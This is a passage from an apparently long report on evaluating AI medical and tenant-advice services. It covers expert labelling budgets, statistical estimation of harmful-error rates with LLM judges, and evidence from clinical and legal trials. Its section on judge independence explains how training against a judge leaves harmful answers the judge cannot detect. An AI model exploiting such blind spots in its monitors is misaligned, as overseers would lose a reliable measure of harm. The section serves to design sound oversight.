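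The adjudicator should also record why the experts differed. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) cites the annotators, their instructions and the concepts they apply as the three main sources of disagreement. If one clinician misread the question, the adjudicator can correct the label. If the instructions never said whether advice to "see a doctor soon" counts as an urgent referral, someone has to rewrite them and regrade similar cases. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent such gaps by having experts agree on standards for eight recurring situations, such as missing facts and urgent deadlines, before anyone wrote a rubric.

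Training the experts doesn't remove all disagreement. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts attended a session on the EU's AI Act and then judged whether descriptions of AI systems complied with it. Three experts judged each description. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha (the same scale as kappa), which the paper describes as too low for strong conclusions.

When the concept itself allows more than one view, the label should record a range of acceptable answers. For an adult with a mild sore throat, clinicians might accept waiting a few days or asking a pharmacist, but reject taking leftover antibiotics. Training can then reward any answer within the range. In *Mining Legal Arguments*, the arbiter had to choose one of the original annotators' labels. For advice, the arbiter should also be free to accept both labels or reject both.

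A range shouldn't hide a dispute about safety. If one clinician says an answer could kill the patient and another says it is fine, the second opinion alone doesn't make the answer acceptable. If adjudication can't settle the dispute, the service should report its harmful-error rate twice, once counting such answers as harmful and once not.

Rare cases may need a specialist. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could skip tasks outside their field. Graders for an advice service should have the same option, because a family doctor's guess about a transplant patient's medicines looks as reliable as any other label.

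### Dividing the patient service's 400 labels

One reasonable division for an ordinary month is as follows. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Use | Labels | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | 200 | First grades for 170 random answers, and 30 second grades |
| Sealed test set | 80 | 20 new cases, with two clinicians on each |
| Training | 90 | 40 cases with a large predicted gap, 25 severity-weighted and 25 random |
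| Disagreements and specialists | 30 | About 12 adjudications and 18 specialist opinions |

The audit gets half the budget because it is the only part that measures what happens to real users, and because serious errors may be too rare to appear in a small sample. A second clinician also grades every answer that the first calls harmful and a random sample of the others. Rechecking only the answers called harmful would catch false alarms but would not show how many harmful answers the first clinician had missed.

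Each sealed case counts as four labels because each clinician needs about twice the usual time. The clinician records which actions are acceptable and which are dangerous, rather than grading one answer, so that the case can test future versions of the model. After a year the service would have 240 cases, minus any that new guidelines had made obsolete.

Training gets less than a quarter because 90 labels a month can't improve the model much. At that rate, collecting as many labels as CARE used in one pass through its data would take more than three years. One clinician per training case is enough, since Wilson and colleagues found that random labelling errors largely cancel out. A mistake that all the clinicians share would remain, so the service should still check its instructions to them against current guidelines.

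The reserve of 30 is based on a disagreement rate of 22.5%, at which the 20 sealed cases and 30 second grades would produce about 11 disputes. The number may be slightly higher because the second grades go mostly to answers that somebody has already questioned.

The division should change with circumstances. Before release there are no real answers to audit, so the 200 audit labels could go to 50 more sealed cases a month. Comparing an old and a new version of the model on 200 fresh questions would use a whole month's budget, or more than four months of the training share. Without extra money for these comparisons, the service can afford only two or three a year, and it should not retrain the model more often than it can test it.

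## Estimating the harmful-error rate from a small expert sample

A service needs to know its harmful-error rate, the share of answers that qualified reviewers would judge likely to cause harm if followed. Experts can grade only a small random sample, and harmful answers may be rare, so any estimate is uncertain. Using a fast, inexpensive judge model to grade every answer can reduce this uncertainty, but usually by less than one might expect.

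### What a clean audit proves

Suppose clinicians grade 400 random answers from the patient service and find no harmful ones. The true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 75 harmful answers among the month's 10,000. At that rate, about 5% of random samples of 400 would contain no harmful answers (0.9925 to the power of 400). Higher rates would produce such a sample even less often, so the service can rule them out with 95% confidence. In general, a random sample of *n* answers with no harmful ones rules out rates above about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

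Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 answers with no harmful errors, which would use the patient service's entire label budget for seven and a half months. If the audit covers only 170 new answers a month, as proposed above, it would take about a year and a half, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

A service could also fail this test even though its true rate is below the limit. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 answers would contain no harmful ones only 22% of the time. After finding one harmful answer, the experts would need to grade about 4,750 answers in total, and find no other harmful ones, to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

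For the tenant service, a clean month of 150 answers still allows a rate of 2%, or 40 of its 2,000 answers.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful answer. If reviewers miss a quarter of harmful answers, finding none in a sample of 400 is consistent with a harmful-error rate of up to 1%.

### Adding a judge model's grades

Suppose the clinicians find 12 harmful answers in the 400, a rate of 3%. The 95% margin of error is ±1.67 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.3% and 4.7%. A judge model grades the same 400 answers and flags 16 as harmful. Of those, 9 are harmful and 7 are false alarms, and the judge misses 3 other harmful answers. Across all 10,000 answers, it flags 420.

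The service can't report the judge's 4.2% as the harmful-error rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the share of answers a judge flags depends on the judge's own error rates as well as the true rate. Here the false alarms outnumber the misses, so 4.2% is too high. The figure could be too low with a judge that missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged.

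Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use such grades safely. The expert sample shows how far the judge is off on average, and the method subtracts that error from the judge's result for the remaining answers:

estimated rate = *J* − (*j* − *e*)

- *J* is the share of answers that the judge flags among those the experts did not grade. Here it is 404 of 9,600, or 4.21%.
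- *j* is the share that the judge flags in the expert sample, 4%.
- *e* is the share that the experts call harmful in that sample, 3%.

The judge overstates the rate by 1 point in the sample, so the estimate is 3.21%. Its 95% margin is

±1.96 · √(Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*)

For each answer, *f* is 1 if the judge flags it and 0 if not, and *Y* is 1 if the experts flag it and 0 if not. Var is the variance, *n* is the number of answers with expert labels (400), and *N* is the number without them (9,600). The margin is ±1.60 points, hardly narrower than the margin from the expert labels alone, because the judge's 10 mistakes add almost as much noise as its correct flags remove.

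The plain method can even do worse than ignoring the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ, that depends on how useful the judge is:

estimated rate = *e* + λ · (*J* − *j*)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value is

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) · Var(*f*))

where Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the judge's flags follow the experts' verdicts. In this case λ is about 0.51. The margin becomes ±1.96 · √(Var(*Y* − λ*f*)/*n* + λ² · Var(*f*)/*N*), or ±1.31 points.

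| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 3.00% | ±1.67 points | 400 |
| Plain method | 3.21% | ±1.60 points | About 440 |
| Tuned method | 3.11% | ±1.31 points | About 650 |

A simpler calculation gives the same tuned estimate. In the sample, 9 of the 16 flagged answers were harmful. At that rate, about 236 of the month's 420 flagged answers would be harmful. Of the 384 unflagged answers in the sample, 3 were harmful. At that rate, about 75 of the month's other 9,580 answers would be harmful. The total is about 311 harmful answers in 10,000.

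All three margins are approximate, because the formulas work best when the sample contains many harmful answers. An exact calculation for 12 harmful answers in 400 gives a range of about 1.6% to 5.2% from the experts' labels alone. If the experts find no harmful answers, the covariance is zero, so λ is zero and the judge's grades add nothing to the estimate, however many there are. The service then has to use the 3/*n* rule again.

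### Why the gain is modest when errors are rare

Adding more judge grades would barely help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that, with random sampling and an unbiased estimate, a judge can multiply the value of expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ is about 0.64, so the 400 labels could never be worth more than about 670, even with unlimited judge grades.

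They also proved that the gain is at most twofold if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. In a harm audit, this limit applies when the judge grades at least as many answers wrongly as there are harmful answers, so the rarer harm is, the more accurate the judge must be to avoid it. The judge in the example is wrong on 10 answers in 400, while 12 are harmful. If the service improved until only 0.5% of its answers were harmful, or 2 in 400, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would still wrongly flag about 7 answers in 400 as harmful. The 400 expert labels would then give only as much precision as about 455 labels without the judge.

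A high agreement rate can hide this problem, just as it can for human graders. The judge agrees with the experts on 97.5% of the answers, but a program that never flagged anything would agree on 97%. Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge with very high agreement can be useless for estimating a rate. A service should therefore measure how many harmful answers a judge catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

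Some methods improve the estimate without changing the judge. In tests on multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's probabilities were consistently more useful than its yes-or-no verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates together with the failure rate, and uses the expert labels to keep those error rates within a plausible range. This introduces a little bias but reduces noise. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when combined with grouping answers by the judge's confidence.

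The largest gain may come from using the flags to decide which answers experts grade. If clinicians graded 100 of the 420 flagged answers and 300 of the rest, and found harmful answers at the same rates as before, the margin would fall to about ±1.0 points. The limits that Dorner and colleagues proved don't cover this kind of sampling. But the 300 unflagged answers would contain only about two harmful ones, so this margin would be a rough estimate.

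### How well judge models match physicians

The gain also depends on the judge's accuracy. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedVAL, a method for training judges without physicians' labels. A language model writes a clean version and a deliberately damaged version of a medical text, and a second model estimates how badly each departs from the source. Training uses only the examples where the estimate matches the intended damage.

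To test the judges, 12 physicians graded 840 model-written outputs from six tasks, including answers to questions about medicines, summaries of radiology reports and Spanish translations of hospital notes. They used four risk levels, from no risk to high risk, and the top two counted as unsafe. The researchers had asked for equal proportions of outputs with different amounts of damage, so the test contained far more dangerous text than a working service should produce.

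Without MedVAL training, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 83.5% of the unsafe outputs and passed 86.1% of the safe ones. After training, it caught fewer unsafe outputs (79.2%) and passed more safe ones (90.6%), so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Weaker models improved much more. The trained GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician, within a small margin, but only 90 of the outputs had grades from several physicians. On those 90, the physicians' agreement about what was safe had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.754.

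GPT-4o's grades would help less at a realistic rate of harm. If 3% of the patient service's answers were harmful, the untrained model would catch about 250 of the 300 harmful answers each month and wrongly flag about 1,350 harmless ones. With the tuned method, its grades would make 400 expert labels as informative as about 445. With the plain method, they would widen the margin of error to ±3.5 percentage points, twice the margin from the expert labels alone. If harmful answers were as common as in the test, the grades would make the labels nearly twice as informative. Newer models may do better, but a service would have to check this on its own answers.

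A judge's agreement rate also depends on whether it has to match one expert or most of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one of them, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time, so reporting only the first figure would make the judge look much better.

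LLM judges' accuracy also varies by type of error. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, no better than the best single judge at 0.75. But kappa ranged from 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's beliefs to 0.97 on whether it failed to refer the user to help.

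### How well they match lawyers

The closest legal counterpart is *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which collected 180 expert reviews of 45 solutions to German legal exam cases. A third of the solutions were written by people, a third by people with AI, and a third by AI alone. The automated judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, and the highest and lowest scores for a solution were on average 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale.

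The judge did worse on AI-written solutions, the only kind an advice service produces, with a correlation of 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also compared the judge with five reviewers, using the grade from the expert who wrote each task as the standard. The judge matched or beat three of them on human-written solutions and none on AI-written ones. All six judges the researchers tried did worse on AI-written solutions. The sample is small, and an exam mark doesn't measure harm to a client, so these results are only a rough guide for the tenant service.

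Other legal results are mixed. *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts check a judge's work on 50 appeal cases and reports a kappa of 0.452. It calls this substantial agreement, but it is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions and wrongly passed only 0.9%. But the judge and the raters (two of the researchers) had the official answer to each question. A tenant's question has no official answer, though the service could give the judge the current statute.

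Splitting the judge's task into smaller ones may help. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) divides a long legal answer into self-contained points before grading it, and reports closer agreement with legal experts than other methods achieved. Using several judges can also help. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three judges raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single judge.

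But agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM judges graded Thai bar-exam essays with an average kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for three human examiners. Most of the gap came from three answers on a point where the marking regulations gave no guidance. The examiners disagreed about those answers, which may reflect the lack of guidance better than the judges' consensus did.

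### Keeping the judge independent

Prediction-powered inference corrects for a judge's average bias, so a poor judge doesn't necessarily make the estimate wrong. But if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, its grades add little information, and its uncorrected count of flagged answers can make the model look safer than it is. If both learned the old peanut advice, the judge will pass every answer that repeats it. Dorner and colleagues also cite evidence that models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. The judge should therefore come from a different model family.

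A judge that supplied the training reward is a worse choice. Training teaches the model to avoid whatever that judge penalises, so the harmful answers that remain are mostly ones the judge can't detect. Suppose training eliminates the 9 harmful answers in 400 that the judge caught and leaves the 3 that it missed. The judge now detects no harmful answers, while the true rate is 0.75%. Its remaining flags are all false alarms and don't help the experts estimate that rate. Training might also have replaced some of the 9 with harmful answers that the judge can't detect, which would push the true rate above 0.75%. For the same reason, developers should not use the audit judge to choose between versions during training.

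Prediction-powered inference also assumes that nobody has tuned the judge on the answers in the audit. If staff rewrite its instructions until it agrees with this month's 400 expert labels, it will look more accurate on those answers than it is on the other 9,600, and the margin of error will be too narrow. Staff should settle the instructions beforehand, using other labelled cases. The experts should also grade without seeing the judge's verdicts, or its mistakes may influence their grades.

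The judge may be better or worse at detecting a new model version's errors, so the service needs fresh expert labels to correct the judge's grades, including when it compares two versions. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration may also set conditions for accepting a model's grades as evidence.

### Sampling by severity and by group

A low overall rate of harmful errors can hide a high rate on one topic. If 10% of the patient service's questions concern children's medicines, a random sample of 400 includes only about 40 of them. Even if all 40 answers were harmless, the true rate of harmful errors on that topic could still be more than 7%.

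The service can instead draw 200 answers at random from this topic and 200 from all the others. Suppose clinicians find 12 harmful answers about children's medicines (6%) and 4 among the rest (2%). Adding them up would give 16 in 400, or 4%, which is too high because the sample contains far too many questions about children. The service must weight each rate by the topic's share of real questions:

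0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%

The margin of error for children's medicines falls from about ±7.4 points to ±3.3, but the margin for the whole service rises from ±1.5 to ±1.8. This trade-off seems worthwhile when the smaller topic includes the answers most likely to kill someone. Clinicians should also record how severe each error is, as the physicians did for MedVAL, because a fall in minor errors could otherwise hide a rise in serious ones.

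The same applies to groups of people. If 5% of users write in Spanish, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 of their questions, and 20 clean answers are still consistent with a harmful-error rate of almost 14%. For the tenant service, a month's 15 clean answers from one jurisdiction are consistent with a rate of up to 18%. Over a year, 180 clean answers would lower that upper bound to 1.7%, provided neither the model nor local law changed. A judge can't make up for these small samples unless it works equally well for each group, and checking that requires expert labels from each group.

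### Errors that the text does not show

Some harmful answers look correct to everyone who reads them because they fit what the user wrote, but the user got a fact wrong. A parent may give the wrong weight for a child, or a tenant may say that a notice arrived on Tuesday when the landlord taped it to the door the previous Friday. More graders would not reveal the error, and prediction-powered inference can't correct for it because it treats the experts' verdict as the truth.

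Reviewers can detect part of the problem by checking whether the model asked for the facts it needed. If it recommended ibuprofen without asking about kidney disease, a clinician can mark that as an error without knowing whether the patient has the disease. A judge needs explicit instructions to do the same. MedVAL's category for omissions covers facts that appear in the source text but not in the output, so it doesn't include questions the model should have asked. Aali and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well when the input lacks necessary information, as questions about medicines often do.

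To find the remaining errors, the service needs information from outside the conversation. It could contact a random sample of people in the audit, with their consent, and ask for a list of their medicines or a photograph of the notice. An expert would then grade the answer again with the new facts. These checks are expensive, so the sample will be small. If the service found no hidden harm in 60 follow-ups, the rate of such harm could still be as high as 5%. It could be higher still if people who were harmed were less likely to reply.

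## Testing with patients, clients and professionals before release

Experts who grade a model's answers judge only the text, but the benefit or harm depends on what the reader does next. A good benchmark score is even weaker evidence, because an exam question supplies every relevant fact, while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and act on it. A service therefore needs to start with cheaper tests that can't hurt anyone, then test its model with people before release.

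### Five tests in order of cost and exposure

| Test | Who receives the advice | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Nobody | Errors on questions that the service's own users have asked |
| Shadow running | Nobody | Failures on this week's questions, with the current documents and software |
| Actors or simulated clients | People with nothing at stake | Whether people supply the facts, understand the answer and choose well |
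| Supervised use | Real patients or clients, with a professional watching | How people behave when they are ill or about to lose their home |
| Randomised trial | Real users | Whether people do better than they would have without the service |

To test on past cases, the developer gives the model old questions from the service's records, and experts grade the answers. This can cover rare emergencies that might take months to turn up again. But if the model asks something nobody asked at the time, such as whether a child has asthma, the conversation can't continue because the answer isn't in the record.

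Shadow running means running a model on real cases while hiding its output from the people making the decisions. It can expose a missing guideline or a form of notice that appears in no past case. Staff can also compare the model's answers with the advice a professional gave in the same case. Shadow running doesn't show how people respond to the model, because no patient or tenant reads its answers.

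Actors and paid volunteers can test a model without risking their health or home. But they work from a script, and a calm volunteer may describe chest pain more clearly than someone who has it. In supervised use, real patients or clients talk to the model while a professional watches the conversation or approves each answer. This safeguard is imperfect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians sometimes rely on a model's wrong answers.

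Only a randomised trial compares similar people with and without the service, because chance decides who gets access. It is usually the slowest and most expensive test, so developers of a service that counts as a medical device should first check which of the US Food and Drug Administration's five forms of clinical confirmation they need.

### When members of the public use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use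 at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the results with what the models mentioned when people consulted them.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to the user | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
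|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out facts. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain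 in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. On exam questions about the same conditions, models scored above 80% for several scenarios in which fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted real people's scores. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

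These percentages come from 2024 models and are out of date. In the ResidencyRL project, the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash underestimated the urgency of only about 4% of difficult cases, but the patients were simulated. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji (2026) discussed the Oxford study alongside one in which ChatGPT Health misjudged emergencies in test cases, and advised patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. It is uncertain how much a better model would help if people still left out much of the relevant information.

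A small service could afford to test its model with users before release. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, excluding fees and staff time.

### Evidence from clinics

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced its AI Consult tool in stages. From February 2024, clinicians could ask the first version for comments on a visit, and Penda scored the comments from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). A later version reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. Across the 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

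*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients benefited. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients treated with the tool's help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% in the other.

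In a review of written records from 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan if the officer had used the tool. This is weaker evidence than an improvement in patients' health would be, because a tool that helps write records can improve the record more than the care.

Officers also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. It judged the tool's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%.

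It is still unclear whether the tool affects the rate of rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and an independent review attributed none of these events to the tool. The researchers call the assistance safe in the abstract, but in the discussion they warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

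Evidence on models that talk directly to patients is at an earlier stage. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google compared AMIE, its medical chatbot, with 21 primary care physicians in 100 simulated cases, each with several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than the physicians'. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE then interviewed real patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic while safety supervisors watched live. The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 completed conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is still consistent with supervisors needing to stop up to 3% of conversations.

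ReachMD reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of these cases, but that the physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. A simulated case might not reveal that weakness, because nobody has to carry out the plan. The clinic study had no comparison group. Google plans to include one in a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider (Google Research, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*).

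### Evidence from legal work

Most of the legal evidence concerns law students and lawyers. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial and found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two later tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Both improved the quality of students' work, and productivity rose significantly on five of six tasks, by 50% to 130%. Students using o1-preview produced some false material, while those using Vincent AI produced about as much false material as students without AI.

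Who benefits from AI depends partly on professional skill. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 students in which AI improved the synthesis of legal sources by 50% to 70%. When all the students later used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved but some strong ones got worse. A tenant doesn't start with a strong draft, but also can't tell whether a revision has made a letter worse.

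AI products can also match lawyers at research. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal questions without knowing who had written the answers. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. But law firms wrote the questions, which specified the jurisdiction to search. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

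People without legal training are less likely to supply the right facts. In a pilot for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a real dispute and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the key facts, while the other students included 68.1% in messages that were almost as long. The sample is tiny, but the result resembles what happened in the Oxford study.

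False citations are the best-documented failure of legal AI. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false information on 17% to 33% of questions, though those products have since changed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured only the share of citations that named a non-existent case or gave the wrong reference for a case. This share fell from about 25% in early ChatGPT models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

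A real case can also be the wrong one to cite. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, asked models to choose the holding (the legal point a court decided) for which a judge had cited a case. When Demir removed the correct holding, six text-generating models chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of questions instead of answering "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. Most were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. Jev, a model designed to give a probability for each option, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions with no correct one, but it also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that had one.

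Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving false citations or claims generated by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for something it did not support. A program that only checks whether a case exists would miss these errors.

Changes in the law cause further mistakes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems about India's amended contract law. ChatGPT made confident errors on 6.7% of them, Perplexity on 15.0% and Meta AI on 31.7%, and Meta AI often applied the old rules.

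Much less is known about people who have no lawyer. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) states that there is no empirical evidence on the quality of the legal advice that chatbots give the public. Shah and Levy found that American judges dismissed about 60% of cases brought by unrepresented people before AI became common and 63% afterwards, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. They still won fewer than 1% of their cases. These figures don't show whether AI helped them, because it may also have encouraged people to bring weaker cases.

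Researchers are running a randomised trial with unrepresented tenants in Los Angeles that combines redesigned paper notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). The trial does not test AI advice. The team is still piloting its AI tools, which check default judgments for legal errors and refer people to legal help.

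### What carries over to label-free training

None of these trials is reported to have tested a model trained for the task without labels. Bean and colleagues used general-purpose models, and AI Consult was GPT-4o with written instructions. The clinic version of AMIE was Gemini 2.5 guided by prompts, although the original AMIE had learned partly from self-play.

The one exception among the legal tests involved a small model that Demir trained to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions, without showing it the correct answers. The model learned to answer and abstain much as Jev does, and presumably learned some of Jev's mistakes too. Demir tested it on multiple-choice questions, not with users.

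The findings about patients and clinicians probably also apply to models produced by label-free training, because a patient may forget to mention a symptom, and a clinician may ignore good advice, however the model was trained. The error rates don't apply to these models, since label-free training creates a new model version, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results depend on the specific version tested.

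Majority-vote training may also make errors harder for users to notice. Someone who asks the same question twice and gets two different answers has a reason to doubt both. If training makes the answers more uniform, that person might get the same wrong answer twice. A model therefore has to pass the tests after label-free training, even if it had already passed them before.

### Release criteria for the two services

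The patient service and the tenant service should write down their criteria before testing begins. The following are proposals, not established standards.

| Test | Patient service | Tenant service |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | No missed emergency in 300 sealed cases | No wrong date in 500 deadline questions, 50 from each jurisdiction |
| Shadow running | At most 3 harmful answers in 400 | At most 1 harmful answer in 300, and no false or unsupported citation |
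| Recruited members of the public | More people choose the right level of care than with their usual sources, and no more choose too low a level | More people find the last day to respond than with their usual sources |
| Supervised use | No dangerous answer in 300 conversations | No wrong deadline in 150 conversations, and the model always asks how and when the notice arrived |
| Randomised trial | People reach suitable care at least as often as those without the service | More tenants respond in time, and no fewer find a lawyer |

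Collecting four labels for each of the 300 sealed emergencies would use three months of the patient service's budget. A program can check the tenant service's dates once a lawyer has verified the rules. In the test with the public, 600 answers in each of two groups would measure the difference between the groups to within about 6 percentage points. This would cost around £1,350 at the Oxford rate of pay.

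The limit for shadow running is less strict than it looks, because three harmful answers in 400 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.9%, or 190 harmful answers a month. But the limit would already fail a model with a true rate of 1% more than half the time, so a stricter one would often reject good models. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the people who receive those 190 answers would have done without the model.

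People who use the patient service could seldom have seen a doctor immediately instead. Many ask outside clinic hours, when their options may be a web search, a free chatbot or waiting until morning. The service should ask users what they would have done without it and give the comparison group the same options. Clinicians should also grade a free chatbot's answers to the shadow-running questions, without knowing which system wrote each answer. If the free chatbot is safer, there is no good reason to replace it with the new service, even if the new service is better than web search.

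Comparing the tenant service with a lawyer would measure it against help that most tenants can't get. Stanford reports that about 14% of tenants in Los Angeles eviction cases had a lawyer in 2023, compared with nearly 92% of landlords. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a court can give when the tenant doesn't respond.

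But comparing the service with no help would make it look too good. In the UK survey by JUSTICE, people who used a chatbot for a legal dispute consulted an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, but less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). This difference is a good reason to count how many tenants find a lawyer, although the survey doesn't show that chatbots caused it.

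The tenant service could use the outcomes listed in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026), the registration of a trial with Los Angeles tenants. These are whether the tenant files an answer, whether the tenant finds a lawyer, and whether the case ends in dismissal, a default judgment or an order to evict. If half of tenants would file an answer without the service, a trial with about 390 tenants in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point increase. Rare harms to patients are harder to measure. Enrolling 100,000 patients would take the patient service ten months even if every question came from a different person and everyone agreed to take part, so its clinicians will have to keep looking for such harms after release.

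If a model fails any test, the developer should correct it and repeat that test and the earlier ones on new cases.

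## Having professionals review advice in service

A model that passes its release tests can still give harmful answers every month. A service therefore has to decide which answers a professional will read, and whether the professional reads them before the user does. Having a professional check every answer is expensive, and doctors who check a model's work miss many of its errors.

### Four review arrangements

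Suppose 300 of the patient service's 10,000 monthly answers are harmful, a clinician needs three minutes to review an answer, and reviewers notice and correct 70% of the harmful answers they review (the catch rate). The table compares four ways to use clinicians' time. The hand-over figures also depend on other invented numbers, explained below.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Harmful answers that reach users | Suitable advice |
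|---|---|---|---|
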